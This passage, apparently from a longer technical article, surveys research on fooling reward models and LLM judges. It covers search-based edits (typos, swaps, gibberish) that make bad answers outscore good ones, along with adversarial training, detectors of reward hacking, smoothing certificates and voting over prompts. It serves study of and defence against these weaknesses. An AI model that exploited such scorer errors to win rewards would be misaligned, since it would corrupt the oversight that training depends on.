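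The researchers also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses from a language model. In some tests they used the chosen responses directly, and in others they trained the language model on them. Other AI judges preferred the results from the penalized reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Choosing the best of 64 is a mild search against the reward model, because a response that exploits one of its errors is likely to score highest. But the 64 responses were ordinary answers, not rewrites of one answer, and nobody searched for wordings that would change the penalized model's verdict.

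Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did search against reward models trained with a similar penalty. They took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones, and edited the worse responses until they outscored the good one. The search scored 256 candidates at each step, kept the best 16 and continued for up to 512 steps. It used three kinds of edit: simple edits to letters and words (such as typos and deletions), word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, and plausible word swaps suggested by another language model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting failed attacks as 512:

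| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Paraphrase training made attacks take about 26% to 31% more search steps, but nearly all of them still succeeded. A heavier penalty didn't reliably help either, since the rank correlation between its weight and the model's robustness was at most 0.14.

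These edits can change an answer's meaning. A bad answer full of typos rarely deserves to beat a good one, so most of the successes are probably real errors by the reward model. Plausible swaps are less clear-cut because they could occasionally improve an answer. Tamber and colleagues searched up to 131,072 candidates for each response because smaller searches made the models look misleadingly robust.

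### Training on searched failures

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust mainly to attacks like those used in training, and the same is true of the reward models in the table. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, but it cut the success rate of plausible swaps only from 99.3% to 97.0%. Combining several methods did no better against plausible swaps.

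Tamber and colleagues found a sharper contrast in rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised an ordinary reranker's score 21.1% of the time. Training on inserted sentences reduced that rate to 0.2%, while training on simple edits raised it to 23.0%.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to produce responses that expose a reward model's failures. The method, Adv-RM, rewards the language model when the target reward model scores its response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, but a second reward model scores it very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that the response is bad, so people don't have to label the results.

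The search found failures in three leading reward models. Human annotators agreed that the model had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they checked. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. By comparison, synonym swaps from TextFooler succeeded 13% to 20% of the time.

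Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They ran the search on the new model, added its failures to the data and trained again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The full procedure used three times as much computing as ordinary training.

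A defense can withstand the attacks used to build it and still fail against stronger ones. Stronger attacks later defeated the ImageNet defenses that only hid gradients. These defenses altered each picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing its range of colors, or randomly resizing and padding it. In 2019, Ford and colleagues counted hundreds of papers on adversarial defenses and knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

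Testing these defenses in Gaussian noise would have taken little compute and could have raised doubts about them early, since none of them passed. For judges, a single random rewrite that changes the verdict by more than jitter would explain refutes any robustness claim that covers it, but passing a thousand such tests doesn't confirm the claim.

Poor results on the noise test for images can also cast doubt on claims of robustness to much smaller changes, because image classifiers have roughly flat decision boundaries. No one has established that anything similar holds for text, so a judge's poor results on one kind of random rewrite are weaker evidence about its defense against another kind.

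When Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM's reward models to train other language models, the outputs kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. This is better evidence for Adv-RM than the failure of its own search, because the training also searches for high scores but doesn't depend on disagreement with a second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models overrate. The failures it finds are also new, low-quality answers, so the results don't show whether the improved model would keep its verdict on a good answer when the answer is replaced by a paraphrase found through search.

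Later methods pair the search with a separate detector or checker. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits on others, which is a more hopeful result than the poor transfer between types of edit. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies a similar procedure to written grading criteria. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a separate quality judge confirms the defect, and the system revises the criteria. The revisions can address only defects that the quality judge recognizes.

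### Averaging over noisy copies

Voting over rotated copies made some image classifiers more robust, but without any guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that voting over noisy copies guarantees some robustness. Their method turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. To label a picture, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common label.

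Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. If someone moves the picture by a distance $r$, all the noisy copies move with it, and the shares change. The winner's share falls most if the region with that label is a half-space and the picture moves straight toward its boundary. In that worst case, the share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\right).$$

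By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma\right).$$

The winner stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ always increases, we can compare the terms inside the brackets. The vote cannot change for any $r$ below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For example, with $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the guaranteed radius is $0.05\times(2.33+2.33)$, or about 0.23. This is also the exact distance to the nearest error in the earlier example of a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies. For a smoothed classifier, the distance is at least 0.23 whatever the shape of $f$'s decision boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

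The guarantee applies to the voting classifier $g$, not to the original classifier $f$. $f$ may still misclassify an image right next to the clean picture, but its answers on other noisy copies outvote that error. Random testing can therefore establish worst-case robustness, but only for a new classifier that takes a vote every time it is used.

That vote costs accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. (A change of length 1 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps each.)

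The vote also takes many runs, because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 99.7%. With two possible labels, that limits the guaranteed radius to about $2.75\sigma$.

### What a text certificate covers

The smoothing argument works for text if two versions of an input produce mostly the same random copies. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) achieved this with a fixed table of synonyms. An attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms from the table. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the text, replacing each word at random from a wider list of up to 100 related words. It then labels each copy and returns the most common label.

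When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the wider list for that position changes slightly. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of the list for word $i$ that any allowed swap leaves in place. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

$$q=1-\prod_i q_i,$$

because with probability at least $\prod_i q_i$ the same random copy can serve for both texts. The winning label is therefore safe if it leads the runner-up by more than $2q$.

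This condition is hard to meet. If an attacker can change 50 words and each list keeps 99% of its entries, $q$ is about 0.395, so the winner needs a lead of about 79 percentage points, or roughly 90% to 10%. If each list keeps only 98%, the required lead exceeds 100 points, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the text.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless got strong results on film reviews. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained BERT from 91% to 20.1%. With smoothing, they certified the correct label for 87.35% of reviews against every combination of substitutions in the table. They certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, for which they used a smaller network.

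The certificate doesn't cover a synonym missing from the table, a reordered sentence or an added phrase. It also treats every pair in the table as interchangeable. If the table listed "motorbike" as a synonym for "ride", as in the TextFooler example, a certified classifier would give both versions the same label whether or not it should. *Text-CRS* (2023) chooses closer synonyms more often, but the result still depends on the table.

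Other methods try to protect against any change to a limited number of words. They keep $s$ of the $n$ words in a text, chosen at random, and hide or replace the rest. If an attacker changes one word, a random copy keeps that word with probability $s/n$, so each label's share of the vote can move by up to $s/n$. The winning label therefore needs a lead of more than $2s/n$ to be sure of staying ahead. Since no lead can exceed 1, protecting against even a one-word change means hiding or replacing more than half the text. That may be acceptable for deciding whether a review is positive, but a judge checking a calculation needs to see most of the calculation.

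In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to ChatGPT-3.5 using only its outputs. They filled the gaps with synonyms, discarded altered copies whose meaning seemed to have changed, and used 1,000 copies per input. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics problems.

Even these small figures are better read as estimates than strict guarantees. The proof assumes the replacements depend only on the words left in place, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. Wang and colleagues also multiply the bound by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how reliably the replacements restore the meaning, so overestimating that factor inflates the radius. In separate tests on the open model Vicuna, an attack called TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of the film-review sentences and 29.8%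 of the news articles.

None of these experiments involved a judge grading free-form answers. A developer could build a rough equivalent by paraphrasing each submitted answer several times, grading every version and taking a vote. This would probably correct the verdicts on the ten bad wordings of the bread answer, since most paraphrases of a bad wording would get the usual verdict. But a certificate would require a bound on how much the paraphrasing model's output could differ between any two wordings with the same meaning, and nobody knows how to calculate that bound.

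### Voting across instructions

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests a simpler kind of averaging, in which a judge scores the same answer under five wordings of its instructions. On three datasets with human scores, the judge's scores under the original wording alone correlated with the human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Averaging over the five wordings raised these correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54.

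Accepting a score only when more than half the wordings gave it produced higher correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But this rule discards items on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest to judge. When the researchers put these items back with their average scores, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, higher than with plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

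To save money, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the full vote. If it predicts a match, the system stops after one query; otherwise it tries more wordings. This method reproduced 86% of the full vote's decisions and reportedly used about two queries per item instead of five. On tasks with more than two possible answers, the original wording alone matched the full vote only 44% of the time. Where the five wordings never reached a consensus, the selective method scored 65%, compared with 79% for the full procedure.

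The saving is probably smaller on difficult tasks. The researchers calculate it by assuming that the system stops early on 69% of all items, but 69% is the share of *stable* items that the classifier correctly identifies. If only 44% of items are stable, the classifier's published error rates imply an average of about three queries per item.

The researchers also didn't compare five wordings of the instructions with five runs of one wording, so they can't tell how much of the gain comes from varying the instructions. And they didn't test the vote against rewritten answers found by searching for ones that fool the judge. All five queries go to the same model, so if a rewritten answer exploits a weakness that doesn't depend on the instructions, most of the votes will be wrong in the same way.
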